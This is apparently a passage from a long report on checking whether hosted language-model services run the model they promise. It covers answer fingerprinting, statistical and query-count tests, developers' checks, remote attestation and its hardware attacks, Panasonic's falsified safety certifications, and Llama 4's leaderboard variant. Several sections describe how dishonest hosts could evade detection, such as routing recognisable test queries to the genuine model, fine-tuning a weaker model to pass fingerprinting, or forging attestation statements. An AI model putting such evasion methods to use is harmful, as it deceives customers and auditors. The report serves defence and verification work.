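| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

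Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many failures. When the researchers tested LLMmap on models they ran themselves, it wrongly rejected 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average. But that trial included only three of the eight models.

Four of the eleven matches are hard to explain as cost-cutting because they are with a larger or newer relative of the promised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The two services that failed the GPT-5 check were matched to GLM-4-9B, a small model from 2024, yet their accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the real GPT-5. A model that size could not come so close, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent the mathematics questions to a better model.

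The evidence of substitution is stronger when the fingerprint and the scores agree. The fingerprint of Service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner matched that of DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first, and the service's mathematics score was 39 points below the official one. Even then, Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended.

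The largest performance gap was on medical exam questions, where the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly and all three resellers scored around 37%, up to 47.21 points lower. The fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, so the gap isn't evidence that they substituted another model. The researchers suspect that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have accepted the service.

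The audit also found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. These results don't apply directly to the bank, which can choose a registered company and an open-weight model. With open weights, the bank can also run a trusted copy of the model and compare its answers with the service's.

### Where statistical tests fail

One way to compare the answers is to ask whether the two sets could have come from the same model. The bank sends the same prompts to its own copy and to the host, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y′* are answers from the host, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the difference between the sets is

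MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

where E means the average. The result is zero if both sets follow the same distribution. To find out how large it can get by chance, the bank shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

Cai and colleagues tried this test on hosts that secretly used an 8-bit copy of the model. For the smaller models they tested, it caught fewer than 20% of the hosts even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. It did better on larger models, but when a host sent only 20% of requests to that copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The test can also miss a much larger change. In the shadow-service audit, it detected no difference for Gemini-2.5-pro at service A on the mathematics questions where accuracy had fallen by 40 points.

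A classifier trained to recognise models' writing styles works well for telling unrelated models apart. Earlier researchers reached about 98% accuracy between different models and 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. Cai and colleagues got about 50%, no better than guessing, when they compared models with their 8-bit copies. Asking the model what it is reveals even less, since models gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually changed the name they gave.

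Benchmark scores barely reveal whether a model has been compressed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%. A host can also recognise questions from a public benchmark and send only those to the real model, much as L-3's chip supplier chose the 18 chips for testing. If a score still looks low, the host can blame the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are and that many customers don't know.

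Even with random sampling turned off, a remote service's answers may not exactly match those from a known copy of the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services this way, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Different graphics processors and serving programs do the arithmetic slightly differently, and one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

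Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. These probabilities are more informative because they shift noticeably when the weights change, even through compression. The customer still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and differences in hardware also shift the probabilities, even when the host is running the right model. The host can choose not to supply them, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned none.

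### How many queries it takes to catch a partial swap

If a host diverts only one request in ten to another model, most answers still come from the promised model, so the bank needs to send enough queries for some to be diverted. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a method called IRIS that calculates in advance how many queries are needed. IRIS asks the service for random digits or numbers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. IRIS learns the biases of the promised model and of likely substitutes, then looks for "tells", answers that would be unusual for the promised model.

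Suppose the host diverts a fraction *ε* of requests, and a diverted request produces a tell with probability *q*. Each query then has a probability of at least *εq* of producing a tell, and *m* queries all fail to do so with probability at most (1 − *εq*)^*m*, which is less than e^(−*εqm*). To keep that below a chosen miss rate *δ*, the bank needs

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

queries. If the host diverts 10% of requests, a diverted request has a 42% chance of producing a tell, and the bank accepts a 5% chance of missing the swap, then *m* = 3.00 / 0.042, or 72 queries after rounding up. The 42% is only an illustration, since the real value depends on the two models. If the host diverts 1%, the bank needs 714 queries.

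The calculation covers missed swaps but not false alarms. If the promised model gives an unusual answer once in a hundred queries, 72 queries to an honest host will produce at least one unusual answer about half the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the promised model must give an unusual answer no more than once in 1,440 queries. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 4,300 answers from a trusted copy, with none of them unusual.

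The version of IRIS that its developers tested at scale allows for some signs of substitution from an honest model, so it needs more queries. Halving the share of diverted requests roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, instead of doubling it. The researchers mixed answers from 17 commercial and open models to imitate cheating hosts. With 80 queries, the test caught 85% of hosts that diverted 30% of requests, but only 30% of those that diverted 10%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which the test could not tell apart well enough, often because the two models were closely related.

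The formula also assumes that the host diverts requests at random. A host that recognised the unusual requests for random digits could send those to the right model. The IRIS paper mentions other researchers who fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting tests.

A test can also be too sensitive for the bank's purposes. When the researchers used IRIS to compare companies that offered the same open-weight model, they found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level code that runs the model. A bank that rejected every host with a detectable difference might have none left, so it has to decide which differences matter and address them in the contract, for example by specifying the number of bits per weight.

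Hosts could make identification easier by cooperating with an auditor. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hidden statistical mark in the short summaries that some services give of a model's reasoning. The auditor picks a secret set of words for each model and trains a small adapter that makes the model use them slightly more often. Anyone with the auditor's key can then test a summary for the mark. A host could still pass by writing the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one, unless something else tied the summary to the answer.

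### Developers' checks on hosting companies

The developer of an open-weight model has its own interest in how other companies run it, because users blame the model for the host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes tools that compare other companies' services with its own. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one that replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the service's tool use with Moonshot's official results.

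Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests released with the Kimi K2.6 model. They first check that the host enforces the right settings, then run benchmarks for reading text in images, understanding images, mathematics, tool use and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers because some faults, including damage from quantization, don't show up in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans a public ranking of hosts, which would spare each customer the expense of running the tests.

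Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and others, but it traced a significant share of the complaints it had received to wrong settings. Outdated chat templates can also spoil the results, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to get Kimi K2 to use tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's service. A failed test therefore shows the bank that something is wrong, but not that the host has swapped the model. A pass is weaker evidence if the host is dishonest, because the host can download most of the tests and recognise them.

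### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on a signed statement from the hardware instead of guesses based on the service's answers. It requires a processor with a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and usually a GPU with a similar feature. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's versions work together. For the bank, the process would go roughly as follows.

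1. The hosting company starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the company's own operating system never receives.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The measured software hashes the weight files before using them and records the result.
4. The GPU starts in its confidential mode, encrypts its traffic with the processor and signs a report on its own state.
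5. The bank's program sends a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, the measurement, the hash of the weights and the public key for the connection. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement.
6. The bank's program checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the hashes are the ones it expects. Only then does it send the letters, encrypted so that only the holder of the matching secret key can read them.

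The bank can get the expected hash of the weights by downloading and hashing the volunteer's 4-bit file. The expected measurement of the software is harder to get because it requires published source code and a reproducible build. A developer that keeps its weights private could publish just their hash, and customers could confirm that they were getting the same model every day without seeing the weights.

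A successful check applies to every request that goes through the verified connection, so the bank doesn't have to rely on its test queries being among the diverted requests. It also detects an 8-bit copy as easily as a completely different model, since either changes the hash. But attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, puts it. If the measured program forwarded one request in ten to another server, the statement would still be valid, so somebody has to read the code to rule that out.

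### Speed and availability

The protection slows models down by amounts that vary widely between tests.

| Test | GPU | Loss of throughput | Extra delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | H100 | 15% | 9% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | H100 | 3% | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | H100 | 15% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | H100 | 17% | 28% |
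| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | 1–3% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | – |

The middle rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) by Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. The paper reports throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as percentages of the slower speed. As percentages of the speed in normal operation, the losses are 15% and 17%. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

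Most of the slowdown comes from communication between chips rather than from running the model. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds for each command the processor sent to the GPU, because the processor has to encrypt it. In a simulation that needed about 181 commands for each step, the protection made generation take 2.4 times as long. Sending the whole step as one recorded batch cut the slowdown to 4%. The B200, a newer chip than the H100, therefore keeps the slowdown small only with software that avoids unnecessary commands. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential AI, sells this kind of service, so it benefits if the reported slowdown is small.

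Customers can already use such services. Google Cloud rents out H100 machines with Intel's protection, which is what Wang and colleagues tested. Confidential AI offers a cloud service on protected hardware and lists Kimi K3 on its website. Meta uses the technology in Private Processing, its system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. But a service can run on protected hardware without letting customers check the weights, so the bank should ask the provider to include the hash of the weights in the signed statement and to share the source code behind the measurement.

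### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection. In 2025 a team at KU Leuven extracted protected data with a device, costing less than €50, that sat between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on newer servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false statements for software running without any protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran a language model application outside the protected environment while it passed every check.

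Both attacks exploit how the processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, and only new hardware can fix this. Another physical attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor works with old data without detecting it. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system.

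Intel (2025) says its technology does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. This matters for model substitution because the party with a motive to cheat may own the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the customer has to trust whoever keeps the hardware but not whoever runs the software, and that both are typically the same cloud company. A single stolen key can sign statements for any number of machines, so the price of the attack equipment wouldn't deter a host that could save money on thousands of GPUs.

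The bank is better protected if the hosting company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, because the host's staff then can't open the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors from an approved list.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), also from September, describes an attack on AMD's system that uses only software and needs no physical access. A malicious operator changes how data travels inside the chip while the server is starting up, which leaves important protections switched off. The operator can then read and change the protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. Renting from a cloud provider would help against this attack only if the provider, not the hosting company, controlled the software that manages the virtual machines.

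The connection can also be a weak point. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

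Outsiders also find it hard to judge how many such flaws remain in the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study listed by IBM Research, calls NVIDIA's confidential computing system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Whom the customer has to trust

| Check | What the customer needs | Whom the customer must trust | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests of hosts | The published results, or the tests and about 15 hours of computing | The developer, and the host not to treat tests differently | Swaps outside the tests or after them |
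| Comparing answers | A trusted copy and dozens to thousands of queries | Whoever supplies the trusted copy | Close relatives, compressed copies and small diverted shares |
| Token probabilities | A trusted copy and a host that reports the probabilities | The host to report them truthfully | Swaps on requests that don't look like tests |
| Marked summaries | An auditor and a cooperating host | The auditor | A different model behind the answer itself |
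| Remote attestation | Protected hardware, published code and the expected hashes | The chip makers, whoever reviewed the code, and whoever can open the server | Forged statements and faults in the code |

A cryptographic proof of the computation could remove the need to trust the chip makers, but it remains far too slow for large language models, according to Cai and colleagues. If the model is open-weight, a simpler option is for the bank to rent a server and load the file itself. It can then check the hash before starting the model, and the hosting company no longer chooses what to run. The bank has to pay for the whole server even when no letters are arriving, and it still relies on the cloud provider not to interfere with the machine.

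## Falsified certifications and test data in electronics

Remote attestation can show that a host has loaded the right model, but the bank chose that model partly because of its developer's test results, which could be false. Electronics buyers face the same problem with makers they already trust. Tracing a part back through its sellers can expose a counterfeit, but if a genuine maker falsifies its own test data, the records still lead to the right factory. Comparing the part with others from that factory won't reveal the fault either, because they all have it.

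In January 2024, Panasonic Industry, a Japanese maker of electronic components and materials, disclosed irregularities in the safety certification of 52 part numbers (product codes) and appointed two lawyers and a professor of quality management to investigate. The External Investigation Committee's *Investigation Report* (2024) counts 93 irregularities across the company, 62 of them intentional. According to Panasonic Industry (2024), 21 of the 93 violated certification standards and the other 72 concerned contracts with individual customers. Jiji Press' *93 Certification Fraud Cases Found at Panasonic Unit* reports that 40 plants were involved.

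The true number of irregularities may be higher. The committee relied on the company's own inspections, which were still under way. It also had help from 21 lawyers at the firm already assisting the company. The company's server held no emails from before July 2021.

### What the certificates covered

Most of the certificates came from UL Solutions (UL), an American organisation that tests materials and products for safety. They covered the laminate sheets used to make circuit boards, the resins that protect chips, and the plastics used in car parts and home appliances.

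Panasonic Industry's *Irregularities in third-party certification of electronic materials* (2024) explains the three ratings at issue. The flammability rating measures resistance to fire. Tracking resistance measures how well a surface resists electrical breakdown, which moisture or dirt can cause. The relative thermal index (RTI) is the temperature at which one of a plastic's physical properties falls to half its original value after 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years.

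UL registers a material with a particular composition, and UL (2023) requires on-site surveillance for as long as the certificate lasts. Inspectors visit factories unannounced to confirm that the mass-produced material still performs as it did when it was certified. Panasonic Industry's plants got around this system in three ways.

### Rewritten measurements

The Koriyama laminate plant had authority to run the long-term ageing tests and some others on UL's behalf. Eleven laminates developed between 2010 and 2021 missed their RTI targets. Staff changed the measurements so that the company wouldn't cancel the products, and UL registered the false values. Staff also rewrote flammability results for two laminates, and bending, stretching and other short-term results for five of the eleven.

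Letting a maker run slow tests in its own laboratory is convenient for both sides, but at Koriyama it meant UL depended on measurements from a company that wanted the product to pass. Some of those involved told the committee they hadn't thought the changes might be improper, because the practice had gone on for years.

Koriyama also falsified results for its customers. In at least four cases in 2015 and 2016, managers told engineers to rewrite failing results from a test of how long a laminate's insulation lasts. An employee involved later moved to the company's plant in Guangzhou, China, where the committee found at least 23 more cases between 2019 and January 2024. One person said the practice at Koriyama had begun before the 2010s. The committee couldn't confirm this because the plant had not kept raw data from 2011 and earlier.

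### Materials changed after certification

At the two Yokkaichi plants, the company changed the proportions of ingredients in materials that UL had certified. It sold the new versions under the original registration without applying to UL. The practice began in the 1980s or earlier for moulding compounds and encapsulation materials, the resins that protect chips.

| Material | Part numbers affected | Below their certified flammability rating |
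|---|---|---|
| Moulding compounds | 60 | 15 |
| Encapsulation materials | 43 | 22 |
| Circuit board materials | 2 | None reported |

The company had no written rule on when to apply to UL. Staff believed they didn't need to if the new version's chemical analysis matched the original's and they judged its flammability to be the same. This belief, which the External Investigation Committee calls a misunderstanding, explains only part of what happened. By about 2005 the factory's own checks had found many materials that failed one of these two conditions. From the 2016 financial year, the head of the factory's quality department raised the problem several times at meetings that the business unit's director attended, but nobody there discussed telling UL or the customers.

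The plant in Ayutthaya, Thailand, did the same with two laminates from about 1996 until April 2024. One of them fell short of its certified tracking resistance.

An unreported change can also begin as an oversight. Around October 2014, another part of the company changed some components in a certified power supply, and its engineers forgot to notify UL. An engineer noticed the omission in 2016, but the company decided that the change posed no safety risk and that notifying UL could wait until the certificate next needed updating. It did not apply for an update until 2023.

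### Special samples

UL's follow-up visits should have caught the changed materials. The inspectors came without warning and chose which part number to test, but they let the factory supply the sample. Starting in the 1980s, the Yokkaichi plants handed over samples of part numbers other than the ones the inspectors had chosen. The company also kept samples from earlier production of circuit board materials it rarely made, in case an inspector asked for one.

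The Ayutthaya plant gave special samples to UL and two other certifiers from at least 2014 until 2021. The Matsue plant did the same for three types of film capacitor, a component that protects equipment from sudden changes in voltage. It sold these capacitors from about 1985 to 2021 although they did not meet the certification standards. According to Panasonic Industry, the special samples contained materials other than the registered ones, so they matched neither the certificate nor the product on sale.

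A surprise visit doesn't help if the factory always has a prepared sample ready. Staff at one subsidiary had been giving a customer false figures for the share of relays (electrically operated switches) that failed during production. When the customer came to examine the production process, the staff, rather than preparing a sample, changed the settings on the inspection equipment so that it would find no defects. The practice lasted from the late 2000s until 2022.

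### False inspection sheets and lot numbers

The Yokkaichi plants had also promised customers that they would inspect particular properties of each material. For 373 of 858 part numbers, they skipped some of these inspections or changed the results. Some of those involved said the plants had agreed to more inspections than they had the staff and equipment to do.

Yokkaichi and two plants abroad also shipped encapsulation materials after the dates agreed with customers, and gave the old material new lot numbers. Customers could still trace a delivery to the right company, but not to the production run that a lot number is supposed to identify. Over three years, the plants shipped 2,200 of 53,468 lots this way, and 137 of 296 customers received at least one of them.

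### How the company found out

The investigation began with a different problem. In April 2023 one division learned that it had started mass-producing parts that did not meet customers' specifications, without telling the customers. Panasonic Industry consulted lawyers, and in October it began checking every part number against what customers had asked for.

The lawyers also surveyed the employees. Admitting an irregularity would count strongly in an employee's favour in any disciplinary case, while anyone who was involved but kept quiet would be punished strictly. In November the inspection team found the irregularities in UL certification, and the company's headquarters learned of them on 27 November.

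Many managers had known for years. An internal investigation had found the altered RTI data and the special samples from Ayutthaya around October 2020, and staff reported both to the division's executives in June 2022. The division's quality manager recalled suggesting that they tell headquarters, but the head of the division could not recall the suggestion. The directors wanted to establish the true RTI values first, arguing that customers would be confused without them. A new head took over that December, and nobody passed on the information until the company-wide inspections.

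Managers at other plants gave similar reasons. At Matsue, the head of quality assurance feared that a report would stop shipments and confuse customers. Staff told the company's president and other senior executives about the capacitors around January 2022. The company did not inform the certifiers or customers, reasoning that sales had ended and no problems had come to light. Jiji Press reported that the committee found misconduct that the president had covered up.

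The lack of complaints was weak evidence that the products were safe. A plastic's flammability rating matters only if something catches fire, and the effects of a false RTI might take years to appear. The External Investigation Committee also rejected the argument in principle, because a maker that promises a certain quality must prove it by the agreed procedure. If a test was unnecessary, the company should have shown the customer why and asked to drop it.

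Earlier attempts to find misconduct had relied on the same managers. Every year since the 2016 financial year, the company had surveyed its compliance with quality rules by having each factory's quality department assess itself. In July 2020, after another Panasonic company admitted submitting estimated sound levels for intercom alarms instead of measured ones, headquarters ordered an emergency survey. Two factory quality managers and the head of their division knew about the irregularities at Yokkaichi but reported no problems. Officials from the parent company interviewed managers that October, and again nobody disclosed the irregularities.

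The staff hotline did little better, receiving no reports about quality irregularities in the financial years 2017 to 2019 and 22 in 2023. Some employees hadn't heard of it, and others saw no need to report something their bosses already knew. The 2023 investigation differed in having outside lawyers, leniency, a threat of punishment and a check of every part number, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. The committee thought many employees would speak up if asked directly.

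### Lost certificates

UL had withdrawn certification from 136 part numbers by 28 June 2024, according to Panasonic Industry's *Partial withdrawal of third-party certification registration from electronic materials* (2024). By then the company listed 153 affected part numbers at nine plants, almost three times as many as it had disclosed in January. It said it had received no reports of problems with the products.

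According to Panasonic Group's *Raising Product Quality Levels and Ensuring Product Safety*, the affected plants also lost their certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, in March 2024 and for IATF 16949, its car-industry counterpart, in May. This happened only after the company itself had disclosed the misconduct. Panasonic Industry (2025) announced that two factories at Koriyama had regained ISO 9001 on 4 December 2025 and that it was still working to regain the certificate for Yokkaichi. The presidents of Panasonic Industry and its parent company each gave up half their basic pay for four months.

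### Kyocera and the companies that bought from such makers

Kyocera, another Japanese manufacturer, had disclosed a similar problem three years earlier. Its *Notice Relating to Inappropriate Listing of Certain Chemical Products* (2021) covers five products certified for flame resistance and a varnish certified for insulation. In some cases, the samples Kyocera sent to UL differed from what it sold. The company notified about 160 customers and stopped taking new orders. It had no reports of problems in use.

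A false rating for a material can also invalidate the certificates of products made from it. Matsusada, which makes power supplies, found Kyocera's resins in some of its products and stopped shipping those whose UL or European safety marks depended on them (Matsusada, 2021). Mitsubishi Electric had to remove the UL mark from motor circuit breakers because a resin from another supplier, Toyobo, did not comply with its certification. The boxes would carry the words "NO UL" instead (Mitsubishi Electric, *Notice of deletion of UL certification display of our Motor Circuit Breakers*, 2021).

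In March 2022, UL also withdrew certification from resins made by Toray. Hirose Electric (2022), which used one of the resins in its connectors, attributed the withdrawal to improper conduct by Toray during UL's follow-up checks. The material had not changed, but Hirose could no longer cite UL's certification for it, so it planned to change the rating in its catalogue from "UL94V-0" to "UL94V-0 equivalent".

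The maker of a finished product can also cause it to differ from what was certified. In another notice, *Notice of deletion of UL certification mark of auxiliary contact blocks* (2021), Mitsubishi Electric says that a resin in its own products was not the one registered with UL. A buyer who checked only whether the contact blocks had a valid UL registration would have missed the change of resin.

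### What the audits missed and what might catch it

Panasonic Industry had internal audits at three levels. Headquarters checked whether plants had a system for preventing irregularities. In the division responsible for the false UL data, auditors sent out a checklist every year and visited some of the plants that returned it. The Koriyama plant's own auditors looked for procedures that followed ISO standards and for evidence that staff had used them. None of these auditors compared the original measurements with the figures the company had reported. The External Investigation Committee does not credit UL or any other outside auditor with discovering an irregularity.

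The three ways of misleading UL call for different checks.

| Method | What UL had | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten measurements | False results for the real material | Comparing reports with raw data, or repeating the test |
| Changed composition | Results for an earlier version | Analysing or testing current production |
| Special sample | Results for an item unlike those on sale | Testing items that the maker did not choose |

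The committee recommended having test equipment record its measurements automatically, so that they would be harder to rewrite. It also recommended assigning more than one person to each job, rotating staff regularly, and spot-checking how each business unit prevents irregularities. It said the engineers who develop and test a product should not also deal with the certifier. It wanted senior managers to handle negotiations with customers, so that engineers don't have to choose between failing an impossible specification and falsifying a report.

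Panasonic Industry's main change for UL certification was to split the supply of samples among three departments. The department that applies for the certificate no longer makes the sample. Another department makes it to the certified specification, while the quality department watches and takes the sample immediately. The company also set up new audit departments at headquarters and planned to have factory quality staff report to the division instead of the plant. The committee warned that this last step would achieve little if the division's own quality department was weak. At several plants, the quality staff had taken part in the misconduct or tacitly approved it.

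Three departments of one company could still agree to cheat, and a sample made to the certified specification does not show what the factory sells. A certifier could avoid both problems by buying the product from a distributor, as an ordinary customer would. The company could not then supply a specially made sample, and testing might reveal a changed composition, but the certifier would still have to repeat the ageing tests to catch a false RTI.

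## Tying an evaluation report to the model it describes

Some of Panasonic Industry's certificates were based on rewritten measurements, and others described materials that differed from those on sale. A developer's evaluation report can be wrong in the same two ways. Suppose the report our bank received gives the developer's model a score of 66.7% on MMLU, the general knowledge test. That score depends on five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

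| Claim | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| Which weights | The developer tested a different version from the one it released |
| Which prompts and settings | The developer used worked examples or a chat template that the report doesn't mention |
| Which test data | The developer used only some of the questions, or had trained the model on them |
| Which scores | Somebody changed the figures or marked wrong answers as right |
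| Which runs | The developer ran the test several times and reported only the best result |

Test settings can mislead the bank even if the developer is honest. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 66.7% for a Llama model that had seen five worked examples before each question. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.9% in the researchers' own test. A 4-bit copy with a different context size scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding replies the marking program couldn't read.

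### What a signed PDF proves

A digital signature on the report proves that the developer issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the tests took place. If the report identifies the model only by name, the signature also doesn't tie the scores to a particular file.

A better report would list the hash of every file the developer tested, along with the prompts, the settings and the test data. The bank could then confirm that the released files are the ones the developer claims to have tested. But the volunteer's 4-bit copy would have a different hash, so the report wouldn't cover the model the bank plans to use.

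If the model's weights are open and the test is public, the bank can repeat the test on its own copy. A test of 500 prompts averaging 200 tokens each uses 100,000 tokens, which would cost about 12 cents on the rented graphics card in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison.

The bank can't do this when the developer keeps the weights private or the tester keeps the questions secret. Testers have a good reason for secrecy, because published questions tend to end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models examined in 2024. Sending secret questions to a developer's own service also exposes them to the developer.

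### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one dates from April 2025, when the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked on Chatbot Arena was a different model from the one people could download. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an experimental version of Maverick reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

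Testers noticed the difference. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise adds that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters.

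LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena also changed its policies and added the released version. A user quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found that version in 32nd place on 11 April. According to AINews, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

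The original score was genuine, but the model that earned it was not available to download. Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, so this differed somewhat from the electronics factories' special samples, where staff hid the switch. A published hash of the tested weights would have exposed the mismatch as soon as Meta released the files. However, a leaderboard that can access a model only through its developer's service can't compute that hash and would have to trust the one the developer provides.

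A model can also change after an honest test but keep the same name, as Mir2k's models on Hugging Face did when their uploader rewrote the templates.

### Unreported variants

A developer can submit exactly the model it will release and still mislead readers by hiding its other attempts. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the leaderboard's scale, a 50-point lead means voters prefer the model in about 57% of direct comparisons.

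Part of such a gain can be real, because some variants are better than others. The rest is luck. Suppose 20 variants are equally good, each answers half of all questions correctly in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a test of 500 questions, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to report about 54% for a model whose true score is 50%.

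The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Schnabl and colleagues ran one 4-bit model on three machines, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU. They attributed the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words.

### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, so that the hardware signs the result and the bank doesn't have to take the developer's word for it. Their design has three steps, and hashes link each step to the next.

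Every step begins with remote attestation of a protected machine. The developer and the auditor then encrypt what they upload so that only that machine can read it, which keeps the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

1. Prepare. This optional step makes a smaller copy of the model. The developer uploads the full model, and the protected machine quantizes it, hashes both versions and returns the copy. It enters a signed statement in a transparency log that the second hash belongs to a quantized copy of the first.
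2. Audit. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test program and the questions. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area where malicious code can't interfere with the measurements. It then publishes one overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. Serve. A protected machine at the hosting company fetches the earlier statements from the log, loads the model and compares its hash with the one in those statements. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise it answers the customer's prompts and signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

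If a developer sent a chat-optimised variant to the auditor and a plainer model to the host, as in the Llama 4 case, the hashes would differ, so the service would not start.

The optional first step weakens this protection. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer serve the full model based on an audit of its quantized copy, which they treat as a valid approximation. But quantization can damage a model, and an attacker can design weights that behave differently once quantized. A cautious bank would accept an audit result only for the exact model it uses, as identified by its hash. In our example, the volunteer's copy would need a new audit, because the contractor's fine-tuning also came after the developer's tests.

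### What the prototype cost

The researchers tested their design with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's protected machines, which had no graphics processor. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the 4-bit model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S graphics card.

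| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model on an ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics card, and the paper's headline figure presents this ratio as the cost of the audit. The protected processor cost about 48 times as much per token while running a smaller copy of the model. At its speed, a 50,000-token test would take seven and a half hours.

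Most of this expense came from not using a graphics processor. Protection itself roughly doubled the price, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same number of usable cores. They expected a version running on protected graphics processors to lower the overhead to as little as five times.

### Tests on protected graphics processors

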